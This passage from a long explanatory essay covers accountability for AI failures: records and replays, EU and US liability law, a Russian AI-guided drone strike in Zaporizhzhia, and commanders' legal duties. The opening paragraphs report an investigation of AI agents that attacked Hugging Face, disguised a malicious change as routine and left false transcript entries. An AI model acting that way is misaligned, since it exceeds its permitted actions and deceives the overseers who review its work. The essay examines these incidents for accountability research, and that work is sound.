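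A transcript could run to millions of words or word pieces, so the researchers left much of the reading to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. As a reader, it made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as a routine one. The researchers saw no sign that it was lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed. The finding about motive therefore depends partly on a tool with known faults, although people read some of the most important passages.

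The researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The report therefore describes in detail what the agents did and their apparent reasons, but it cannot show whether they would have left Hugging Face alone if their tasks had been possible. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, search their training data, read full transcripts and interview staff.

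### What different records can prove

Investigators can use a log, a saved copy of the model and a replay, each to answer a different question. The table uses the example of the missed melanoma.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A log | Which photograph the network received, what it answered, and what the doctor saw on her screen | Why the network gave that answer |
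| A saved copy of the model | How often that version misses melanomas like hers | Which photograph it received that day |
| A replay of the saved copy on the logged photograph | Whether it gives the same answer again, and which changes to the photograph alter it | Whether anyone could have foreseen the error |

A log is reliable only to the extent that it is protected against errors and tampering. In Tempe, investigators could compare Uber's data with data from Volvo's separate control units, and the two agreed on how the car had moved. The false entries in OpenAI's transcripts are a reason to keep at least one record that the system under investigation cannot alter.

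A saved copy must include the settings and surrounding software as well as the weights. The hospital may have updated its network several times in the year before anyone discovered the woman's cancer. If the company kept only the latest version, nobody can test the one that misread her photograph.

The playback in Tempe displayed data the car had recorded, whereas a replay runs the data through the system again. If the saved network classifies the mole as harmless a second time, a mix-up of photographs becomes less likely. If it classifies the mole as suspicious once someone edits out a shadow, the shadow changed the result in this case.

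Replays are less conclusive for language models, whose output is usually partly random. If an agent takes a harmful action in 30 of 100 reruns, investigators know that it has a strong tendency to do so in that situation. If it never does, the true rate could still be up to about 3%, by the 3/*n* rule from earlier. It would also be very hard to recreate a situation in which 1,200 agents were reacting to one another's messages. If a replay changes the system's action, as in Volvo's simulation, the result depends on assumptions about everything that happens afterwards.

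Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. The name is confusing because "black box" here means a device that helps explain an accident, rather than a system whose internal processing is hard to understand.

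Someone has to decide what the recorder will store before knowing what kind of accident will happen. If Uber's system had recorded only its steering and braking, investigators would have seen a car that failed to brake, with no sign that it had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Recording everything is expensive, and it can intrude on privacy, as the camera pointed at Uber's operator shows.

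### When the law asks about intent and foresight

Investigators can stop once they know what happened, but a court must also apply legal tests, some of which depend on what a person intended or could foresee. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argues that opaque AI can cause both kinds of test to fail.

Suppose an investment fund uses a neural network to make as much profit as possible. The network learns to place large orders and cancel them before anyone can accept them, which misleads other traders about demand. The law on market manipulation usually requires an intention to mislead. The fund's managers intended only to make a profit, and nobody can find an intention by reading the network's weights.

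A similar problem affects causation. In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm. The less developers can predict about their system, the more easily they can say that they could not have foreseen the harm.

The Tempe crash suggests that Bathaee's argument is weaker for causation than for intent. The log showed how the system's behaviour led to the collision. Uber could not have predicted the system's sequence of classifications, but it could have foreseen that a car not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks would eventually encounter one. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks it could anticipate from its system's limitations.

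Better records are less useful for establishing intent. A log of the fund's orders shows what the network did. Even if the network were a language model that had written about misleading other traders in its chain of thought, that text would not show that the managers wanted this or knew about it.

Bathaee opposes making AI developers pay regardless of fault, partly because he expects this to discourage innovation. He proposes a sliding scale instead. Courts would keep the ordinary tests when people can follow what a system does and supervise it closely. When a system is opaque and acts on its own, they would ask whether its owners were careless in using it, for example by not testing it or not limiting what it could do. For the trading fund, a court would examine the managers' precautions, for which there should be evidence, instead of intention.

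### A claim under the EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, an approach Bathaee opposes. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier when a product is complex.

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which still appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, but a correction in May 2026 moved it a day earlier. Member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

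Suppose a company starts selling its skin-cancer network in January 2027, and the network misses the woman's melanoma that spring. She sues the company. To see the company's evidence, she first has to show that her claim is plausible. She has the network's "harmless" result and a specialist's opinion that the photograph showed a likely melanoma, which might be enough.

The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees them, and it can require the company to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. According to the directive's preamble, as published by the Council of the European Union, the company may also have to compile new documents from information it already holds. The woman could ask for a table showing how often the network misses each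 type of melanoma. If the company does not disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes the network is defective.

A missed cancer does not by itself prove a defect, because even a good network misses some melanomas. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the company's table shows that the network misses 30 of every 100 melanomas of the patient's type, and the court decides that patients are entitled to a network that misses no more than 10, she has shown a defect from the error rates, without explaining the network's weights.

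The error rates also help show causation. If the better network would have caught every melanoma that this one caught, the defect accounts for 20 of every 30 missed cases. The probability that it accounts for hers is therefore about two-thirds, unless more is known about her case. National courts differ in how much weight they give such statistics. But she may not need them, because once she has proved the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

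The evidence might be less clear if, for example, the company tested too few melanomas of her type to give a reliable error rate. If she still faces excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity, she only has to show that a defect or the causal link is *likely*, and the court must then presume it. The preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". She doesn't have to explain the network's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove.

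If the law requires a product to be able to log its own operation and it can't, the court presumes that the product is defective, which also helps the claimant. This gives a manufacturer a good reason to build in a recorder, even though the recordings may be used against it in court.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that her cancer had already spread when the hospital took the photograph, so a correct result would not have prevented the harm. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence fails if researchers had already published a method that would have exposed the weakness, even if the company had never heard of it. Member states may restrict the defence for certain types of product.

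The company can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the doctor, although it may later be able to recover part of the money from others. It also can't rely on a contract that disclaims liability to her. This removes much of the protection that Nissenbaum described as ownership without liability.

These rules shift some of the burden of proof because a full explanation of the network may be impossible or unreasonably hard to get. They don't require the company to produce one.

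### Rules that require an explanation

The product liability rules cover death, injury, and damage to property or data, so they would not help someone who was refused a loan. European law gives that person a right to an explanation instead.

Under the EU's data protection law, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the credit assessment.

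The court suggested that telling people how much different personal data would have changed the result could be useful. The bank could therefore rerun the applicant's details with a higher income and tell her whether the result changed. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough, so sending her two million multiplications would not satisfy the ruling. If a company says that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

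The ruling requires an explanation of the procedure "actually" used, so one that is easy to understand but unfaithful to the network arguably falls short. A bank that chooses a convenient result from several conflicting attribution methods could therefore break the law. It is less clear how much detail courts will expect about a large neural network, since the ruling does not require a lender to use a model that people can read.

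Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, even if the decision isn't fully automated. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A clerk who used a system's risk score as one consideration among several could explain both without explaining how the system calculated the score.

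Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then.

### Two American cases

American courts have sometimes accepted much less than an explanation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score, the estimate of future crime discussed earlier. COMPAS's developer treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not learn how the method had weighed the information about him. He argued that this violated his right to a fair legal process.

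The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It noted that he could check the answers and public records the score was based on, and that the score was not the only reason for the sentence. It told judges not to treat a score as decisive. It also required future scores to carry warnings, including that the method was secret and that studies had raised questions about its fairness to minority defendants.

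The warnings give a judge reason to be cautious but do not help her decide whether a particular score is wrong. A defendant can check that the records list two earlier offences but can't find out how much those offences raised his score. The obstacle was secrecy, so the court could have ordered disclosure.

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had not adequately warned them about its limits.

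In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving its Autopilot system. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The claims concerned where Tesla allowed people to use Autopilot and what it told them about the system, so the jury did not need to know how Autopilot's weights worked.

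The claimants did need the car's records, but Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash. An expert for the claimants then recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it. Under the new EU directive, a court could presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer failed to disclose such evidence when ordered to. The claimants in Florida had no such presumption and had to convince the jury that the car was defective.

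## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills civilians?

After a car crash, an agency or a court can usually ask the manufacturer for its records. When a weapon kills civilians in a war, the people who know most about it are in the attacking army and seldom share anything, so investigators on the other side have to work from wreckage. Ukrainian investigators did this in the summer of 2026, after a Russian drone killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

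### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flying in a group of about six dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It hit the wall of an apartment building in its path and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

On 24 August, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators had concluded that no person picked the drone's final target. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the findings, *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, people launched the drone towards the petrol station and its onboard software then selected the exact point to hit. Developers had trained the software to recognise objects such as propane tanks, so the drone was probably heading for one.

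The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam that carries up to 5 kilograms of explosive. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had reported on 1 July that a Molniya without a control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site. Soon afterwards he warned that Russian forces were using large numbers of an autonomous version in Zaporizhzhia, according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*.

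The account of the July strike comes from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic staff, who had the wreckage but belong to one side in the war. The American newspaper's reporters saw two similar drones that had not exploded, and photographed a small computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed that both computers were its Jetson Orin model, which costs a few hundred dollars. This is independent evidence about the hardware, but not about what the software did. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, said that if the findings are confirmed, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a targeting system killing civilians.

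Reports differ on where the evidence came from. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials said they could read the computer of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but notes that the New York Times did not show that drone's wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the computers came from the wreckage of other Russian drones. If the code came from another drone, the conclusion about the Zaporizhzhia drone depends on both having carried the same software.

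Reports also differ on what the drone hit. On the day of the attack, the regional head, Ivan Fedorov, reported two dead and nine wounded and said the drone had struck the station's grounds, according to TSN's *РФ вгатила по заправці у Запоріжжі*. Later accounts agree that three people died and that the drone hit a building. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), states that the drone independently selected and struck the station. Both points are wrong according to the fuller reports, in which people selected the station and the drone never reached it. The first error matters for blame because it attributes a human decision to a machine.

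### What the wreckage shows

The investigators' evidence concerns several parts of the drone, and they could read some of them much more easily than others.

| Part of the drone | What investigators reported | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | A camera but no antenna, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering the drone as it attacked | Whether it chose a target or followed a fixed route |
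| Stored images of the terrain | Pictures that the drone could compare with the view from its camera | How it could stay on a course that people had set | Who set the course |
| Code listing types of target | Objects to recognise and attack, including propane tanks | What people wanted it to attack | Which object it picked that day |
| Trained network and final camera images | No published findings | Nothing yet | Why it classified what it saw as it did |

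Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna does not prove autonomous targeting, because a drone without one could fly a programmed route. The investigators' case depends on both the missing antenna and the code, which they could read because nobody had encrypted the computer.

The code shows what the network was for, but nobody has publicly explained any of its classifications. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, thinks its developers trained it in virtual reality. If so, it may have learned details of the simulation that real petrol stations lack, as the tank network in Zednik's story learned the weather. If investigators have the network's weights, they could test this without interpreting them, by showing the network thousands of pictures of tanks, cars and people and counting its mistakes. They would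 also need the images from the weapon's camera to find out what the network picked on 6 July.

Nobody has publicly explained why the drone failed to clear the building either. The stored images may not have shown how tall it was, or the drone may have started its dive too early. In either case, the network could have recognised a propane tank correctly and steered straight for it with a building in the way. Even a perfect explanation of how it recognises tanks might then not show why three people died.

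The people who launched the drone may also have only a partial view of what it does. If it has no radio, it cannot send back pictures of what it attacked. Beskrestnov says Russian online channels offer money for videos of hits by Shaheds, a larger type of drone, and he thinks the Russians want the videos to check how well the drones' visual navigation works.

People can still use what little they know about a network to protect themselves. In Zaporizhzhia, they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. To try this, they only had to know that the drones look for those tanks. It is unclear whether this works, and the Russians would also find it hard to tell.

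### The decisions people made

Russian forces had chosen petrol stations as targets well before this drone took off. TSN's *Оккупанты с утра бьют по АЗС* describes the attacks as a response to Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian refineries and on tankers carrying fuel to occupied territory. Le Monde counted more than 150 stations targeted in two months. Somebody also decided to include propane tanks among the drone's targets, sent it to a station in a city and launched it on a day when drivers and staff were using petrol stations.

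The software chose only where to strike at the station. Even a direct hit on a tank would have endangered anyone filling up a car. The deaths therefore resulted from a risk that the attack's planners could see without knowing anything about the network.

The drone described in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) used software that detects propane tanks. The software does not assess whether a petrol station is a lawful target, so people had either settled that question before launch or ignored it. Analysts quoted in the article said that the strike left machines to interpret the laws of war, which overstates what the software did. Autonomy removed the chance for someone watching a video feed to notice a child near the tank and turn the drone away, though a Russian operator might not have done so.

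Nvidia was less directly involved in the attack. The company said that it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, did not design it for military use and cannot track it after a sale. The same computer could run a delivery robot, and Nvidia had no say in the decision to make the network look for propane tanks. It is still fair to ask what the company does about resellers.

Autonomy can also distract people from a simpler cause. In February 2026, during American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. Because American forces were using AI to help process targets, some people suspected the software. Press reports on an early American military inquiry instead attributed the strike mainly to human error, in particular outdated intelligence about a building that had once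 been part of a neighbouring naval base. If that is right, interpreting a neural network would not have revealed the main cause. Investigators would need to establish who should have updated the records and who should have checked them before the attack.

A Ukrainian test has the opposite problem from Zaporizhzhia, because the order is known but the result is uncertain. In June 2026, New Scientist reported that a Ukrainian drone manufacturer had confirmed a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The drones reportedly left no recording of what they attacked.

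It is fairly clear that whoever gave that order would have to answer if a civilian had been there, because they chose to treat everything in the area as a target. But without a recording, nobody could tell from the drones' own data whether they had attacked a civilian. A simple video recorder would have provided that evidence, which nobody could get by interpreting the drones' weights.

### Sparrow's argument that nobody can be blamed

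In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that some autonomous weapons would make it impossible to blame anyone fairly. He holds that an army may fight only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes, since treating a death as nobody's concern fails to respect the person who died. He then imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft has reasons of its own, such as avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considers who might deserve the blame:

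- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. The more the aircraft learns and decides for itself, the less its programmers control what it does.
- **The commander** sent the aircraft out knowing the risk. But if it really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the commander for a choice he could neither predict nor control.
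- **The machine** made the choice, but people cannot meaningfully punish something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control fully but is too young to bear full responsibility.

This argument doesn't fit the Zaporizhzhia drone well. The drone had no reasons of its own, and it chose among types of object that people had listed, at a place people had picked. An officer who orders an attack on a petrol station is still to blame even if software decided which tank to aim at. Whether the programmers are to blame depends on what they knew. If they included propane tanks so that drones could attack civilian petrol stations, they can't say that the attack surprised them.

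Armies have always had shells that fall short and aircraft that crash, so someone who sends explosives low over a city can foresee that some will hit the wrong building, even if he cannot say which one. This applies to the crash too, although Sparrow's defender could point out that nobody chose the apartment building.

The argument becomes stronger when people specify less. In late October 2026, Beskrestnov described drones that an operator can instruct to follow a railway line, find a train and attack the locomotive. He also told Novyny.LIVE, in *Російські дрони зі ШІ самі знаходять цілі*, that such drones can detect warehouses and gatherings of people. Suppose one of them mistakes a queue outside a bakery for a group of soldiers and attacks it. Its commander didn't choose the street or the people, but he sent a machine that looks for gatherings into a place where civilians gather. He can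 still be blamed for recklessness, though not for intending to kill those people. Under the law of war crimes, that difference can decide whether a court convicts him.

It is unclear how often Russia uses drones in this way. Beskrestnov said that dozens of Molniyas with this technology were attacking on the Zaporizhzhia front every day. Earlier that month, an interviewee in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) said it was probably too soon to speak of mass use, though he did not have the full picture.

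### How the gap varies by weapon

Sparrow's conclusion is often applied to autonomous weapons in general. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Responsibility Gaps* (2023), Wood objects that these weapons differ greatly and that only some are likely to create a responsibility gap. The table applies Wood's distinction to five kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | What people decide | What they cannot predict | Room for a gap |
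|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by fixed rules | The rules, the place and when to switch it on | Little, apart from malfunctions | Small |
| A drone that attacks sources of radar signals | The area and the type of signal | Who is standing near the radar | Small |
| A drone sent to a chosen site, where a trained network picks the aim point | The site and the types of object | Which object it picks, and some of its mistakes | Limited to what happens at or near the site |
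| A drone whose network searches a wide area | The area and the types of object | Where it attacks, and what it mistakes for a target | Large |
| A weapon that goes on learning after its release | The starting point | What it will come to treat as a target | Largest |

The investigators' description puts the Zaporizhzhia drone in the third row. Several headlines called it "fully autonomous", which hides how much its users had already decided.

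The size of the gap depends on both the network and how people use it. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his country had tested its own autonomous system in occupied Crimea against fuel storage and military equipment. A mistake by the same network would probably endanger fewer civilians at an isolated depot than on a city street. A commander who does not understand the network can still reduce the risk by limiting where the weapon flies and for how long.

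Opacity widens the gap in the fourth row the most. Suppose the weapon's network mistakes long civilian lorries for missile launchers. A commander who knew this and still sent the weapon over a motorway would clearly deserve blame, but one who could not have found out has a better excuse.

### What a war-crimes court has to prove

On the day of the strike, Ukrainian law enforcement opened a criminal case for violating the laws and customs of war, combined with intentional murder, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. To convict anyone, prosecutors have to name a person and show that person's state of mind.

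An attack like this might involve several crimes under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. One is intentionally directing an attack at civilian objects. An object is civilian unless it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A petrol station that mainly supplies army lorries may be a lawful target, but one that serves only local drivers is not. A Ukrainian drone commander, Mykola Kolesnyk, had banned his soldiers from meeting at petrol stations near the front, so attackers might claim they expected soldiers there. A court would have to examine what they knew about this station.

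The network's opacity is hardly relevant to that charge, because the evidence would be the orders, the course programmed into the drone and the intelligence about the station. The crime does not require the drone to hit its target, so the crash is no defence. Intentional murder is harder to prove, because prosecutors would have to link the attackers' intention to the deaths.

Even if the station was a lawful target, the attack could be a crime if the person who launched it knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Under the statute, people usually intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have taken to require virtual certainty.

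Here a network's opacity can protect a commander. Suppose he sends drones to look for military lorries, and tests show that in 5 flights out of 100 the network attacks a civilian vehicle instead. For one flight, the chance of this is 5%, which is far from certain. For 100 flights, the chance of at least one such attack is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A commander who knows the network's error rate may be almost certain that the campaign will kill civilians, though he expects each flight not to. A prosecutor could argue that he had the necessary knowledge about the campaign as a whole, but would still have to show that the expected harm was clearly excessive. If nobody had tested the network, the commander could say that he did not know its error rate, which would give him a better defence than an officer who had asked more questions.

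Courts could avoid this result by accepting recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in defining wilful attacks on civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. Under that standard, a commander who released an untested weapon in a city could be guilty even if he did not know how often it fails. The Rome Statute's ordinary standard is stricter, and lowering it would also make it easier to convict soldiers for honest mistakes with conventional weapons.

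### Commanders who did not give the order

A senior officer who orders an attack can be directly guilty of a crime. Command responsibility applies instead when the officer's troops commit a crime and the officer fails to stop or punish it. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that the officer had effective control over the troops, knew or should have known about the crime, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures.

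Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind. If the soldiers who launched it honestly believed that it would attack only military lorries, they may have committed no crime for their general to prevent. Prosecutors would then have to show that the general himself committed a crime. This problem does not arise when an attack is deliberately aimed at civilian petrol stations, because the soldiers who launched the drones could themselves be guilty.

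Opacity also affects what an officer should have known, but it matters less as failures accumulate. Ukrainian officials say that Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If commanders learned in June that some of the drones were crashing into homes, they had reason to expect more crashes in July, even if no one could explain them. Commanders can more easily claim that they received no such reports when a drone sends nothing back. But Ukrainian officials publish casualties within hours, so an officer who avoids reading about the results of his own attacks has a weak excuse.

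In Zaporizhzhia, secrecy is probably the larger obstacle. Prosecutors need to know which unit launched the drone and who approved the target. Reading every weight in the drone's neural network would not reveal this. The information is in Russian military records, which a Ukrainian court cannot force Russia to disclose. Even if prosecutors identify a suspect, they may be unable to arrest him.

### What the Russian state owes

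International law also holds states responsible, and state responsibility depends least on what any one person knew. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, a state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do and must pay compensation where its violations warrant it. The state is responsible even if nobody identifies the officer who launched the drone, and even if software chose the aim point, because soldiers used the drone as a weapon.

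Somebody still has to show that the attack broke a rule. If the station was a civilian object and Russian forces aimed at it, the violation is clear. If it was a lawful target, Russia could argue that it took proper precautions and that the crash was an unforeseeable malfunction. An explanation of why the drone failed to clear the building would help test that claim, as would records of how often other Molniyas had crashed. Russia has those records, but Ukraine can only estimate the crash rate.

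The families of the dead can submit claims to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023 to record losses caused by the Russian invasion. The register does not pay claims, and Russia has not agreed to pay them. These families are a small share of all the families bereaved by the war. The United Nations verified at least 437 civilian deaths in Ukraine in July 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN mission reports highest monthly number of civilian deaths and injuries* (2026), and most were caused by missiles, bombs and drones whose targeting nobody has described as autonomous.

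## Must a commander understand a weapon before using it?

Courts judge attacks afterward, but international humanitarian law also places duties on the people who plan them. A commander can lawfully fire a shell without knowing the chemistry of the explosive, as long as she knows roughly where it will land and what it will do there. People disagree about whether knowing an AI weapon's likely effects is enough, or whether she must also know why it selects the targets it does.

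The law sets three duties in attack:

- Distinction: attack only combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and take constant care to spare them.

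In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, argues that all three duties require some knowledge of why a system picked a target. Officers have to make a reasonable judgement, which is hard without knowing the relevant facts. One of his examples is Habsora, a system that identifies targets for the Israeli army. Israeli officials credited it with raising the number of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day.

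The basis of an output can mean either the evidence behind it, such as a photograph or an intercepted call, or the way the network combined that evidence. An officer can often see the evidence without knowing how the network combined it. Sullivan wants officers to know both, but his argument for knowing the evidence is stronger.

### Distinction

A known error rate may be enough for objects that are easy to recognise by type, provided the commander also knows the conditions. Suppose that in tests a network flags 95% of military lorries and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. The table shows its expected results in two places with 1,000 lorries each.

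| Place | Military lorries | Civilian lorries | Military lorries flagged | Civilian lorries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply road near the front | 900 | 100 | 855 | 2 |
| Motorway | 20 | 980 | 19 | About 20 |

On the supply road, nearly every lorry the network flags is military. On the motorway, about half are civilian, even though the network's error rates are the same. To see the danger, a commander has to know the error rates and the mix of traffic, but not what the network responds to. But her figures no longer apply if fog or an unfamiliar make of lorry changes the error rates.

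Error rates are less useful when a person's status depends on what he is doing. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Sullivan quotes an American naval handbook, which says that international law does not define "direct part", so soldiers must decide honestly from all the relevant facts available. Suppose a system flags a man digging beside a road at night, and it is right about 19 such people in 20. He may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe, and the figure does not show which. The law also requires soldiers to treat someone as a civilian when in doubt. The commander therefore needs evidence about this particular man, such as a video of what he put in the hole.

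### Proportionality and precautions

People can test some parts of a proportionality assessment but not others. If a program estimates how many people are in a building, testers can compare its estimates with real counts, and a commander can then use the program much as she uses a table of blast distances. But nobody has a list of correct answers for military advantage, and Sullivan cites Germany's view that it cannot be calculated in the abstract. If a network made the whole assessment and returned only the word "proportionate", nobody could work out its error rate, so the commander would need its reasons and would have to weigh them herself.

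*Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) describes another possibility, in which commanders decide in advance how much civilian harm they would accept for each kind of objective. This leaves the judgement to them and sets it out in a rule that anyone can read. But the rule can go out of date during the attack. For example, destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage before an enemy column crosses it and almost none afterwards.

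The duty to take precautions depends most on information about the particular target. Sullivan argues that a commander cannot easily verify a target without knowing what information led the system to it and how the system weighed that information. Knowing this is useful because if a system marks a building as a weapons store on the grounds that lorries stop there every night, an analyst can check whether it is a bakery. But the commander may also be able to verify a target without an explanation, for example by sending another drone to look. Neither check is possible once a weapon is out of radio contact, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia was, so the commander has to take precautions when choosing where and when to use it.

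### Predictable or understandable?

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes predictability from understandability. An AI system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can follow the reasons for what it does. A weapon can be one without the other, as the examples in the table show.

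| | People understand how it works | Nobody understands how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Commander can predict its effects | A ship's gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed, in an area without civilian aircraft | A network that recognises one type of tank, after thousands of tests in the desert where the army will use it |
| Commander cannot predict its effects | A drone that attacks any radar of a certain type, in a town where she does not know who lives near the radars | The same tank network in a city where nobody has tested it |

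The radar drone follows a simple rule, but it does not detect civilians near the radar. A commander who understands the rule knows she needs to find out whether civilians are there before launch. The tank network's processing is hard to understand, but she could meet the duty of distinction when using it in the desert if tanks there are always military.

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) discusses Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is very reliable, its operators cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. He thinks the useful question is whether people can predict what the drone will do when it meets a particular obstacle.

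Understanding a weapon helps most in conditions where nobody has tested it. If engineers knew that the tank network responded to the shape of the turret rather than to tracks in the sand, they would have some reason to expect it to work on a street, though they would still need to test it there.

### The review of new weapons

A commander does not have to work all this out alone, because Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. According to Salmanowitz, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it is indiscriminate by nature or likely to cause unnecessary suffering. Many experts think that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves as long as some uses are lawful. If they are right, the important part of a review is the list of conditions under which soldiers may use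 the weapon.

In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, June 2026), William Boothby, a retired legal officer of Britain's Royal Air Force, raises ten questions about opaque systems. He asks whether good test results are enough to justify using a system if nobody knows how it reaches its answers, since it may have been right for the wrong reasons.

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a minimum for each kind of use. He suggests that a system might have to score ten out of ten for a decision to use nuclear weapons. Commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits the review sets. If the reviewers approve the tank network only for open desert, a commander can rely on their review there but not in a city.

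This arrangement moves the need for understanding from the commander to the reviewers. Boothby says testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make a system go wrong, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI itself, and must test for them all. Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete for an opaque network. Interpretability tools might reveal more factors, such as an unexpected dependence on shadows, but reviewers will also have to restrict a weapon's use to allow for faults they have missed.

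Boothby also asks what happens when armies link several AI systems. Suppose one system identifies a building, another estimates how many people are inside, and a third chooses the bomb. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 86% of cases (0.95³). If their errors are connected, for example because they all use the same outdated map, reviewers cannot calculate the combined figure from separate tests and have to test the whole chain.

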